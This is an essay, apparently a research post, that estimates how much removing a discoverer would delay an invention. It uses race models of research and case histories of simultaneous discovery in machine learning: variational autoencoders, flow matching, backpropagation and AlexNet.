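Lipton then estimated the rate from five theorems that two people had proved at about the same time. The theorems had been open for 6 to 53 years, about 25 on average. If the community generously treats proofs up to a year apart as independent, about 4% of prominent theorems should have two discoverers. He was still puzzled, because the real share seemed higher in the fields he knew best.

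Several of his readers thought this was because problems get easier as other people's results supply new tools. The mathematician Tim Gowers gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Only one person solved it, but earlier work by Richard Hamilton had made it much more approachable, which raised the chance that several people would solve it.

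Knot theory has a more extreme case. In the autumn of 1984, a mathematics journal received four announcements of the same new polynomial for telling knots apart, virtually within a few days of each other. The four groups had worked independently, but Vaughan Jones's recent polynomial had inspired all four. One reader thought mathematicians could easily have found the new polynomial in the 1960s. If so, the rate of discovery was close to zero for 20 years and then extremely high for a few weeks.

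If the rate of discovery were constant, the second group to solve a problem that took 20 years should be many years behind the first. A gap of only a few days is strong evidence that something had recently changed. The person who changed it may have been much harder to replace than any of the people who then solved the problem. The polynomial would have arrived at almost the same time if any one of the four groups had been missing, but without Jones all four might have been late.

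### A race between equal groups

Economists use the same mathematics for companies racing to make an invention. Glenn Loury published the standard model in 1979, and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde revised it in 1980. In the model, each company's discovery rate depends on its research spending, and the first to succeed wins the prize.

In the simplest case, n groups all have the same fixed discovery rate, r. Their combined rate is nr, so the average wait for the first success is

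1 / (nr)

If the other groups carry on without hearing the news, they have a combined rate of (n − 1)r, and the average gap before the runner-up succeeds is

1 / ((n − 1)r)

Now remove one group at random before the race begins. The remaining groups take 1/((n − 1)r) years on average instead of 1/(nr), so the added delay is

1 / ((n − 1)r) − 1 / (nr) = 1 / (n(n − 1)r)

This is the gap divided by n. A randomly chosen group has one chance in n of being the one that would have come first, and the field has to wait for the runner-up only in that case.

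If five groups each have a discovery rate of 0.2 a year, the first discovery takes 1 year on average, and the second comes an average of 1.25 years later. Removing one group at random delays the first discovery by an average of three months. But if we already know which group came first and remove that one, the expected delay is the full 1.25 years. People who ask about a famous laboratory are usually asking about this second case, because they picked the laboratory for its successes.

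Groups are rarely equal. If the removed group supplied a share s of the combined rate, the added delay is s/(1 − s) times the original wait. For one of five equal groups, this gives three months again. If the group held half of the total, the delay is a year, and if it held four-fifths, four years. So counting the groups in a field isn't enough to estimate the delay, because a field with one strong group and nine weak ones can behave much like a field with a single searcher.

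Small delays can also add up. Suppose that a technology takes ten such steps, that each step can start only after the previous one is finished, and that the same one of five equal groups is missing throughout. Each step takes three months longer, so the technology arrives after 12.5 years instead of 10. If the missing group instead accounted for half the rate at every step, the delay would be ten years. If the groups can work on all ten steps at once, the technology arrives when the slowest step is finished, and losing one of the five equal groups adds about nine months instead of 2.5 years.

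Removing a discoverer causes less delay if the field is also waiting for something else. Suppose a method is useless until graphics processors become cheap enough to run it, which will take another two years. If the runner-up finds the method within those two years, removing the first discoverer delays nothing. The runner-up might take longer, so removing one of the five equal groups at the start of the two years still causes an average delay of about six weeks, down from three months. If the processors are five years away, the average delay is about six days. Barnett and colleagues estimate that compute was what held back GPT-4. If they are right, that model was in this position. The calculation changes if the missing group would also have paid for the processors.

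The model also holds each group's effort fixed, which is unrealistic, and economists disagree about whether this overstates or understates the delay. In Loury's version, a company commits its research money at the start and invests less when it has more rivals, so removing one company makes the others invest more, which shortens the delay. In Lee and Wilde's version, a company keeps paying until somebody wins and spends more when it has more rivals, so removing one makes the others spend less, which lengthens the delay.

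### When few people are searching

Losing one group matters much more in a small field. In this table, each group's discovery rate is 0.2 a year, and only the number of groups changes.

| Groups | Average wait | Average gap | Delay from removing one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| 5 | 1 year | 1.25 years | 3 months |
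| 10 | 6 months | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 20 | 3 months | 3 months | 5 days |

If only one group is working on a problem, removing it means that nobody makes the discovery until someone new takes up the problem. Doubling the number of groups from five to ten halves the wait for the discovery but cuts the delay from losing one group by more than three-quarters.

The table quantifies Merton's 1963 warning about problems with too few searchers. He allowed that a second team might be wasted on a routine problem, but he thought a second or third could be "anything but wasteful" on a basic one. He suggested that somebody should work out the number of teams at which one more would hardly improve the chance of a solution. He admitted that he had barely formulated this question, let alone answered it.

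He also saw a use for the runner-up that the race model leaves out, because the model assumes that everyone adopts a discovery after the first success. Scientists have often published discoveries that nobody noticed until someone else made them again. Two or three independent announcements are harder to miss than one, and they help confirm the result. So a co-discoverer who finished second may still have brought forward uptake, the point at which the field starts to use the discovery. Removing that person would then cause a delay even though the first discoverer had already published.

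Clancy used the rates at which scientists get scooped to estimate how long an ordinary idea would wait for another discoverer. If a researcher drops an idea and the chance of anyone else publishing it stays at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If the 2% to 3% is the risk over a two-year project instead, that chance rises to between 74% and 82%. He thinks that most papers and patents, if erased from history, would probably have no independent replacement within two decades. But he cautions that the rate may not stay constant, since an idea can become easier to find as related knowledge grows, or harder if researchers move on to something else.

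For an idea that many people can see is important, he tries a rate of 10% a year, which would leave only 12% of such ideas unfound after 20 years. He therefore considers the main trunk of knowledge fairly robust, unlike its branches and twigs. There is good evidence that researchers do crowd onto important problems. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what biologists knew before starting work, and found many more groups working on the promising ones. The most popular cluster of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical cluster. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved averaged 26 citations over the next five years, against 17 for the rest.

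But even 10% a year is slow by the standards of the argument about AI. It implies an average wait of about ten years, and an even chance that no one has found the idea after six and a half. An idea can be nearly certain to turn up within a generation while its chance of turning up this decade still depends heavily on one person. For the loss of a discoverer to delay the idea by only a few months, the remaining searchers need a combined rate of several discoveries a year, which is a far stronger condition than being likely to find it eventually.

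### Two short gaps in machine learning

Two methods for generating images and other data are clear examples of a short gap. For each, separate teams posted closely matching results within about a month of each other.

One is the variational autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an example, such as a photograph, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the photograph from the list. An ordinary autoencoder is not much use for making new photographs, because the decoder turns most lists of numbers into nonsense. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder instead produces a range for each number, with a centre μ and a width σ, and the training procedure draws a number z at random from that range. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but penalises ranges that stray far from a standard bell curve. After training, the decoder can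 turn fresh numbers drawn from the bell curve into a new image.

The random draw was the difficulty. To train a network, a computer works out how a small change to each connection would change the error, and it can't do this directly through a roll of the dice. The solution was to write the draw as

z = μ + σε

where ε is random noise that comes from outside the network. For any given ε, a small change in μ or σ now has a definite effect on z, and the calculation can proceed as usual.

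Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted this method online on 20 December 2013 in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind in London, posted theirs 27 days later, on 16 January 2014, in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. Kingma and Welling later added a note to their paper acknowledging that the DeepMind team had developed its work independently. Kim and colleagues used similar evidence in physics, counting papers as independent simultaneous discoveries if the authors explicitly acknowledged their counterparts.

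The other method is flow matching, which turns random noise into an image by moving it gradually in the right direction. To train the network, one takes a sample of noise, x₀, and a real image, x₁, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁

Here t runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the image. The network takes only xₜ and t as input and has to predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀. Many lines joining different pairs of noise and image pass close to the same point, so the network learns their average direction. To make a new image, one starts from fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction.

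Three groups posted versions of this in the autumn of 2022. Xingchao Liu, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu, at the University of Texas, came first on 7 September. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden, at New York University, followed on 30 September, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues, mostly at Meta, on 6 October. The Texas group added a way of straightening the paths so that the network could generate an image in fewer steps, and the New York group allowed curved paths as well as straight ones, but any of the three versions would have given the field the central idea. Stability AI used the Texas group's version in Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator it announced in 2024.

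As with the knot polynomial, a recent advance had put the result within reach. Over the previous two years, diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image a little at a time, had become the leading way to generate images. Flow matching simplified them. If all three groups had missed it, people would have kept making images with diffusion models, so even a long delay in finding it might have set back the abilities of image generators only modestly.

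Posting dates measure these gaps imperfectly, because they record when a team finished writing, which may be months after it had the idea. Kingma, for example, had already posted a paper in June 2013 that rewrote random quantities in much the same way, though without the encoder. Deadlines also bunch papers together. All three flow-matching papers went to the same conference, whose deadline was 28 September 2022, so the order in which they were posted is weak evidence of who thought of the method first. A team that sees a rival's paper may also rush out its own, which would have appeared somewhat later without the rival.

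For estimating delay, the date when others could have used the runner-up's version matters more than the date of the idea. Without Kingma and Welling, the field would have had the variational autoencoder by 16 January 2014, or a little later if the DeepMind team had rushed to publish in response to their paper. Without the Texas group, flow matching would have arrived about three weeks later. Research of this kind takes months, so probably neither runner-up started from the first paper.

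The runner-up to the next discovery in the same field could be much more or less than a month behind, because gaps vary enormously even when the underlying rate is constant. In the race model, a single observed gap of 27 days is reasonably consistent with an average gap of anything from 9 days to about 17 months. These two cases are also well known as multiples because their gaps were short. If the DeepMind team had been a year behind, it would probably have read the Amsterdam paper and worked on something else.

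Calendar time is the right measure for working out a delay, though not for every purpose. *Revolutions in Chemistry*, a discussion of what counts as a scientific revolution, quotes Merton's view that discoveries far apart in "calendrical time" can be nearly simultaneous in "social and cultural time" if two societies had reached a similar state of knowledge.

To estimate that delay for a particular advance, one has to answer four questions.

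1. Who was the runner-up? A named group with a working result is much better evidence than a general impression that the idea was in the air. Its version need not match the first, but it has to do the same job.
2. How long was the gap? It should run from the date when people could use the first version to the date when they could have used the runner-up's. If the field ignored both for years, the date of uptake matters more than either.
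3. Was the runner-up independent? If it had read the first group's paper, or merely heard that the method worked, the observed gap shows how quickly it could follow, and the gap without the first group would probably have been longer.
4. What was scarce? If the field had plenty of ideas but not enough compute, losing one discoverer may have cost nothing. If it had the compute and the ideas but only one group willing to bet on them, losing that group could have cost years.

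## Backpropagation, found several times between 1960 and 1986

The variational autoencoder and flow matching both rely on backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each connection in a neural network affects the network's error. Several people arrived at it, or at something very close: engineers planning flight paths, a Finnish student studying rounding errors, a Harvard student trying to express Freud's ideas mathematically, and a psychologist in San Diego. Neural network researchers hardly used it until the mid-1980s, about 25 years after the earliest version.

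### How it works

A small example network has one input, one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) and one output. The input is x = 2. The connection into the hidden unit has a weight, or strength, of w = 0.5, and the connection out of it has a weight of v = 2. We want the network to output 1 for this input.

The forward pass runs the network as it stands. The hidden unit multiplies its input by the weight, which gives s = 2 × 0.5 = 1, and puts the result through a smooth S-shaped curve called the sigmoid:

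h = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) = 0.731

The output is y = vh = 2 × 0.731 = 1.462, which is too high. A common measure of the error is half the squared difference, ½(1.462 − 1)² = 0.107.

The backward pass starts from the output and asks how fast the error would grow if each quantity rose slightly.

1. The error grows with y at a rate of 1.462 − 1 = 0.462.
2. Since y = vh, the output grows with v at a rate of h. So the error grows with v at a rate of 0.462 × 0.731, or about 0.34.
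3. The output grows with h at a rate of v, so the error grows with h at a rate of 0.462 × 2 = 0.924.
4. The sigmoid's slope at this point is h(1 − h) = 0.197, and s grows with w at a rate of x = 2. So the error grows with w at a rate of 0.924 × 0.197 × 2, or about 0.36.

Both rates are positive, so both weights should fall. Subtracting a tenth of each rate changes v from 2 to 1.966 and w from 0.5 to 0.464. The network now outputs 1.409, and the error is 0.084. Training repeats this many times over many examples.

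Multiplying rates along a path is the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. Backpropagation is an efficient way of applying it. The 0.462 from the first step served for both weights, and in a large network the same sharing happens at every layer. When a hidden unit feeds several later units, the computer adds up the effects that pass through each of them. The slow alternative is to nudge one weight at a time and rerun the network. NETtalk, a network of the mid-1980s that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights, so this would have taken 18,630 runs for every example. Counting only multiplications, the backward method costs about three times as much as a single run, however many weights there are, according to Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*

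Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly, but most early neural networks used units that jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold. If the hidden unit above had jumped at zero, it would have output 1, and a small change to w would not have changed that output. The rate for w would have been zero, so training would never have adjusted w.

### What each discoverer had

| Discoverer | What they had | Link to neural networks |
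|---|---|---|
| Henry Kelley (1960) and Arthur Bryson (1961) | Rates passed backwards through the stages of a controlled system | None |
| Seppo Linnainmaa (1970) | An efficient method for any network of smooth calculations | None |
| Paul Werbos (1974) | A general method, which he used to fit a political forecasting model | Brief discussion |
| Werbos (1981) | The same method | Explicit proposal |
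| David Parker and Yann LeCun (1985) | Similar learning rules | Designed for them |
| David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams (1986) | A learning rule, with experiments on what hidden units learn | Designed for them |

Kelley and Bryson worked on control theory, which looks for the best way to steer something over time. An aircraft's controls at one moment affect everything that happens afterwards, so it is natural to work backwards from the destination. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, points out that these systems passed information only from one stage to the stage before. Their designers did not explicitly deal with connections that skip a stage, or save work where most connections are missing, though he allows that this may have seemed obvious to them. Stuart Dreyfus, who had simplified the derivation in 1962, restated the training of a neural network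 as a standard control problem in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (1990). Whether Kelley and Bryson found the same thing therefore depends, as with the steam turbines, on how similar two methods must be to count as the same invention.

Linnainmaa's method was fully general. He developed it to work out how small rounding errors in a long calculation affect the final result. He described it in a master's thesis in Finnish and published some of the results in English only in 1976. Griewank reports that Linnainmaa got little response until the late 1980s. Someone modelling chemical processes had apparently found the method about five years before Linnainmaa. Griewank found it again in the summer of 1987, when it was already famous among neural network researchers.

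Werbos had neural networks in mind. According to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, he told an interviewer that he got the idea from Freud's notion of psychic energy flowing backwards along associations. His Harvard thesis committee would not accept a thesis on backpropagation itself, so in 1974 he submitted one that used the method to forecast nationalism. In *Backpropagation Through Time*, Werbos later defined the core of the method as calculating rates of change "exactly and efficiently in any large system" of smooth functions. By that definition, Linnainmaa found backpropagation before Werbos did.

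Rumelhart derived backpropagation in yet another way in 1982. He started from an existing rule for training a single layer, extended it to a deeper network by treating the network as if it were linear, and then put the sigmoids back. He, Hinton and Williams published the method in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986).

In one of their experiments, which Hinton (1989) describes in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a network trained with backpropagation learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. It received only arbitrary labels for the people and relationships. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. Its hidden units had come to represent each person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, which the labels did not encode.

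### Who knew of whom

Rumelhart knew that Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, had tried to send errors backwards in the early 1960s. Rosenblatt used the phrase "back-propagating" but had only rough rules for doing it. Rumelhart said he did not know of Werbos, Parker or the control theorists when he found his own version. The 1986 paper has four references, including one to LeCun's 1985 paper but none to Werbos, Parker or Linnainmaa.

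Werbos disputes part of this. He told Olazaran (1991), for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, that he believed the idea had spread from him by word of mouth. In 1981 he had asked Charles Smith, then at MIT, to support work on backpropagation in neural networks. By Werbos's account, Smith refused and later helped fund Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart firmly denied any influence and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publishing. Olazaran could not settle the matter. But LeCun in France and Parker in the United States seem to have worked independently too, so the case for simultaneous invention doesn't depend on whether Rumelhart's denial is true.

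The 1980s discoveries, like those of the four knot polynomials, came close together, which suggests that something had recently changed. One change was Hinton and Sejnowski's Boltzmann machine of 1983, which showed that a network with hidden units could learn. Olazaran thinks it encouraged others to look for learning methods for different kinds of network. But Rumelhart had found his version of backpropagation the year before, so the Boltzmann machine can't explain all of the discoveries.

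### The argument over credit

In 2019 Honda gave Hinton a prize and listed backpropagation among the technologies he had created. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose own group has done influential work on neural networks, published a long critique. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes his complaint that Honda had credited Hinton with "fundamental inventions of others whom he did not cite".

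Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had, and admitted that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, which he believed made it popular.

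In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) describes the work of Rumelhart and colleagues as an experimental analysis of a known method, and agrees that it demonstrated useful internal representations. So he and Hinton largely agree about who did what, but disagree about how much credit a demonstration deserves and whether the later citations were good enough. Schmidhuber complains that people who republished the method in the 1980s ignored earlier work even in later surveys. That is only partly fair to Hinton, whose 1989 survey names Werbos, LeCun and Parker as independent discoverers, but not Linnainmaa or the control theorists. Schmidhuber acknowledges that he is not a neutral historian, but nothing in Hinton's reply contradicts his chronology.

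Hinton's defence damages the argument for inevitability more than Schmidhuber's attack does. If backpropagation came to matter because of the demonstration, the list of earlier discoverers does not show that anyone else was about to make it matter.

### Why it took so long

Slow computers are the obvious possible explanation for the delay. Schmidhuber estimates that computing was about 1,000 times cheaper in 1985 than in 1970. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and a leading critic of neural networks, told Olazaran that backpropagation typically took 100,000 repetitions, and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. But his collaborator Seymour Papert told Olazaran that the 1986 experiments were so small that anybody could have run them in the 1960s without much funding.

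Papert meant this partly as a put-down, but the arithmetic supports him. The family-tree network had 576 connections between its units. A forward and backward pass takes about 3,500 multiplications and additions, so 100,000 repetitions take about 350 million. A large computer of the early 1960s could do roughly 100,000 of these operations a second and would have finished in about an hour. NETtalk would have taken more than 30 hours for the same number of repetitions. Computer time was expensive and research involves many failed runs, so slow machines must have discouraged people, but they did not make a first demonstration impossible.

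Neural networks also had a poor reputation. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks without trainable hidden units could not do some very simple tasks, such as telling whether two inputs match. They suspected that adding layers would not help much. Werbos said that he took his solution to Minsky in about 1971 and that Minsky rejected it, arguing that everyone knew neurons produced only ones and zeros, so nobody would believe a model with smooth units. When Olazaran interviewed him, Minsky remembered the idea but said he had rejected it because he thought it was impractical and likely to get stuck at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves but that is still far from the best.

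Werbos had little luck elsewhere. His committee found one version of his work too complicated and a simplified one too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. One member, Yu-Chi Ho, had written a control theory textbook with Bryson that contained a closely related method, but by Werbos's account he doubted that this one would work. Werbos also gave his thesis to a specialist in pattern recognition, who let it get buried on his desk. These are mostly Werbos's recollections from years later, but Papert agreed that anyone who wanted to work on backpropagation in the 1960s or 1970s would not have got much funding.

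Nobody working on neural networks found backpropagation before 1969, even though the field was popular in the early 1960s and Rosenblatt and Bernard Widrow both tried hard to train hidden units. The field's reputation after 1969 can't explain this. Widrow later said his group "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. They already adjusted single units by following the slope of the error, but kept using units with a sharp threshold. Liu finds this baffling and puts bad luck first among the possible reasons, followed by the belief that real neurons were all-or-nothing. The control theorists had the mathematics at the time but were working on other problems.

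Hinton's initial rejection of backpropagation is the best evidence for the importance of a demonstration. When Rumelhart explained the method to him in 1982, Hinton told him why it wouldn't work, then argued that it would get stuck in local minima anyway. He tried it on one obscure problem, was disappointed, and went back to Boltzmann machines for more than a year. When he finally asked his students to program backpropagation, none of them would, so he did it himself over a weekend. He nearly gave up again because the weights on his first test did not look as he expected, but then he noticed that the error was zero.

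Hinton believed in neural networks, had adequate computers and had heard about the method from its inventor. He also had research money, which Werbos lacked. American federal agencies had funded work by Hinton, Rumelhart and their colleague James McClelland since around 1980, according to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*. So neither slow computers nor the field's reputation accounts for these last few years. Hinton lacked evidence that backpropagation worked well in practice, and nobody could get that without trying it. By 1989 he could report that poor local minima were rare if the network had a few more units than it needed, and that the serious problem was slowness.

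Papert doubted that an earlier demonstration would have changed anything, because the idea of improving a system by small steps had been around for years and nobody was paying attention. But a general idea that people distrust is very different from a network that has learned what a generation is. LeCun had his own version of backpropagation and good reason to play down that of Rumelhart and colleagues, yet he wrote in 1988 that the historical and scientific importance of their version "should not be overlooked".

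### What removing a discoverer would have changed

Without Linnainmaa's work, neural network research would probably have gone the same way. Without Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, the field would still have had the learning rules of LeCun and Parker by 1985, so the idea itself would hardly have been delayed. But somebody else would have had to run persuasive experiments and get people to look at them. Terry Sejnowski, who built NETtalk with Charles Rosenberg, is a weak candidate because he learned the method from Rumelhart in 1983. A delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess, but the dates of discovery can't confirm it.

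The 1970s fit less well with Barnett and colleagues' claim that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. By about 1971 Werbos had the method, knew what it was for, and could in principle have run a small demonstration. A more sympathetic committee, or a different answer from Minsky, might have led others to adopt the method a decade earlier.

It is much less clear that this would have brought modern AI forward by a decade. Schmidhuber counts four decades from Linnainmaa's thesis to the general acceptance of backpropagation for training networks with many layers, which came only once researchers ran them on fast graphics processors. If hardware was the main constraint, much of the time lost in the 1970s may not have delayed modern AI. An earlier start would still have given more people experience of training neural networks by the time the processors arrived.

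## Deep networks on graphics processors, 2009 to 2012

Backpropagation let researchers train networks with many layers, but for two decades those networks rarely worked on anything as complicated as an ordinary photograph. Several groups changed this between 2009 and 2012 by training them on graphics processors. The best-known result is AlexNet, which three researchers at the University of Toronto used to win a contest for recognising photographs in 2012. A group in Lugano, Switzerland, had been winning smaller contests with similar networks since 2011, so the Toronto researchers had a rival with a working system, and the gap between the two groups looks short.

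### How a convolutional network works

AlexNet and the Lugano networks were both convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from one small patch of the image, whereas a unit in an ordinary layer is connected to every unit in the layer before. Convolutional units at different positions also share a set of weights, called a filter, instead of each having its own.

A filter might cover three pixels by three, with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row. If black is 0 and white is 1, a patch that is white in its right-hand column and black elsewhere gives 1 for each row, or 3 in total. A patch that is white all over gives −1 + 0 + 1 for each row, or 0 in total. Sliding the filter across the image produces a map with high values wherever dark turns to light from left to right. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to choose them. Later layers apply their own filters to the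 maps from earlier layers and can respond to more complicated shapes. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small block, so the exact position of something in the picture matters less.

Sharing weights makes the network much smaller. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which comes to about 35,000 weights. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need about 44 billion.

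The network still requires an enormous amount of arithmetic, but the work suits a graphics processor. Each of the 290,400 units in that first layer multiplies 363 inputs by 363 weights and adds up the results. No unit depends on another's result, so many can be computed at once. An ordinary processor does a few of these sums at a time, while each graphics card in AlexNet's computer had 512 small processors working in parallel. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Lugano group gave each unit its own thread, a small stream of calculation, and grouped the threads so that those using the same weights ran together.

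Moving data on and off the card can waste most of this speed. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, found that multiplying two large tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, and the card spent only 0.5% of that time calculating. To avoid this, they kept the network's weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches.

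### Stanford, Lugano and Toronto

People had tried graphics processors for neural networks before. Until 2007, programmers had to translate their calculations into drawing operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), by the Lugano group. That year Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips, released CUDA, a system for programming them more directly. Even before CUDA, one pair of researchers made a neural network 20 times faster in 2004, and another team sped up a convolutional network fourfold in 2006.

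Raina and colleagues at Stanford worked on deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled examples. They trained one with 100 million weights, when comparable networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. Training took about a day instead of several weeks.

Hinton's group in Toronto was also using graphics processors for speech recognition by 2009. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that a former student had recommended them in about 2006. In 2009 he told a conference audience of about a thousand researchers to buy them. By his account, the speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google soon switched to neural networks to identify the sounds in speech. The use of graphics processors for neural networks was therefore itself a case of simultaneous invention, and no single group was essential to it.

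In Lugano, Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their colleagues started with ordinary deep networks in 2010 and had a fast convolutional one by January 2011. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, an anniversary account of his own group's work, lists four contests that it won before AlexNet:

- Chinese handwriting, in May 2011
- traffic signs, in August 2011
- dividing images into their parts, in the spring of 2012
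- finding signs of cancer in large medical images, in September 2012

The traffic-sign result was the most striking. The Lugano system misread 0.56% of the signs, compared with about 1.2% for people, according to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). The closest rival neural network, by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun, had about three times Lugano's error rate.

AlexNet entered a harder contest, the annual ImageNet competition, which drew on a collection of about 15 million labelled photographs and used roughly 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the right label is not among a system's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next entry.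 They averaged the predictions of seven networks, but one network alone scored 18.2% and would still have won easily. That network had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games.

The next best entry relied on hand-designed features, the approach most computer vision researchers preferred. Within a year or two, most of them had switched to deep networks.

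### Whether Lugano was a runner-up

The Lugano group was better equipped than the usual story of AlexNet suggests. Its computer already had two graphics cards of the model that the Toronto group used. In February, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported that the Lugano group had also trained on a collection nearly as large as ImageNet's contest set. This table compares the group's network for Chinese characters with AlexNet.

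| | Lugano's Chinese characters | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 938,679 | about 1.2 million |
| Categories | 3,755 | 1,000 |
| Image size in pixels | 48 × 48, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
| Weights | at most about 3.5 million | 60 million |
| One pass through the images | 3.4 hours | about 1.5 hours |

The 3.5 million figure follows from the sizes of the network's layers. So the Lugano group had plenty of examples and categories, but its images were small and its networks were much smaller than AlexNet.

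Both groups also reported nearly equal error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories that Krizhevsky had helped to create. In February 2012 Lugano's best error rate was 11.2%, from an average of eight networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 11% for one of their networks.

To move to large photographs, Lugano would probably have needed a different kind of unit. It used units with an S-shaped response, which flattens out for large inputs, so that backpropagation has little slope to work with. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

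f(x) = max(0, x)

In one test on CIFAR-10, a network with rectified units reached a given level of accuracy six times faster than one with the older units. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, its training run of five or six days would have taken about a month with the older units. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought training that slow would have kept them from experimenting with such large networks. But Hinton and a student had published on rectified units in 2010, so the Lugano group could have adopted them.

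AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off half the units in certain layers at random for each training example to discourage the network from memorising its examples. Schmidhuber argues that neither dropout nor rectified units were required to win vision contests. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he may be right about dropout, since Hinton recalled that it helped by about one percentage point and AlexNet won by nearly eleven.

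The Toronto group knew about Lugano's work by the time it published, since the AlexNet paper cites two of the Lugano papers and compares its way of dividing a network between two cards with Lugano's design. The two were therefore not independent by the strict definition. It is much less clear that Toronto needed Lugano's example. Hsu (2025) reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum, that Krizhevsky had already written code for training convolutional networks on graphics cards when Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet in 2011. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sutskever dated his realisation about large networks to "about 2010 or 2011", which could be before or after Lugano's first convolutional results.

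Lugano's independence from AlexNet matters more to the question of delay. Without Toronto, the Lugano group would still have had its code, graphics cards and contest wins. But it would have needed a reason to enter the ImageNet contest, which it had not entered in 2010, 2011 or 2012.

Hinton told Mitchell that LeCun realised a neural network could win the ImageNet contest and tried to get his students and postdoctoral researchers to work on it, but they all declined. LeCun had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation since the late 1980s, and his team had come second to the Lugano team on traffic signs. If Hinton's recollection is accurate, LeCun was more intent on entering the contest than the Lugano team was, and needed only one willing person with the right skills.

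Toronto nearly had the same problem, because Hinton did not really want to work on ImageNet either. He summed up the project for Hsu with "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work". Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent about a year adjusting it. Not every laboratory could have matched his unusually fast code.

A group at Google and Stanford was a third possible runner-up to AlexNet. In 2012 Quoc Le, Andrew Ng and colleagues used a neural network to classify ImageNet pictures into about 20,000 categories, as LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition* describes. They ran it on 16,000 ordinary processor cores instead of graphics cards and improved substantially on earlier results, according to Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*. Their network differed from AlexNet in many details, but the group was well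 funded and already training large networks on ImageNet.

With three such groups around, one or two years seems a reasonable estimate of the delay if Toronto had not entered in 2012. The delay could have been longer, because the contest was in trouble. The 2011 winner had barely improved on the 2010 winner, fewer teams had entered, and Fei-Fei Li, who ran the project, was reluctant to hold it a third time. If the best result in 2012 had been 26.2%, 2012 would have been another year of almost no progress. A rival might then have had to persuade vision researchers by publishing papers. Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's team because it used neural networks.

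The Lugano group's experience suggests that this would have been slow. Hsu thinks the group's wins did not sway other researchers because they were on smaller data sets. As with backpropagation, several groups had something that worked, but the field did not adopt it widely until a demonstration convinced the sceptics.

### Sutskever's estimate

In 2023 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, by then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether the deep learning revolution would have happened around the same time if he, Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever answered, "Maybe like a year delayed?" When Patel expressed surprise, Sutskever raised his estimate to a modest number of years at most.

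His reason was that graphics processors would have kept improving anyway. Faster processors make a network easier to train and reduce the skill required, since programmers no longer have to make their code as fast as possible. ImageNet was very difficult to use when it came out, but a few years later people could have easily downloaded it and experimented with it. He added that nobody can re-run history to check.

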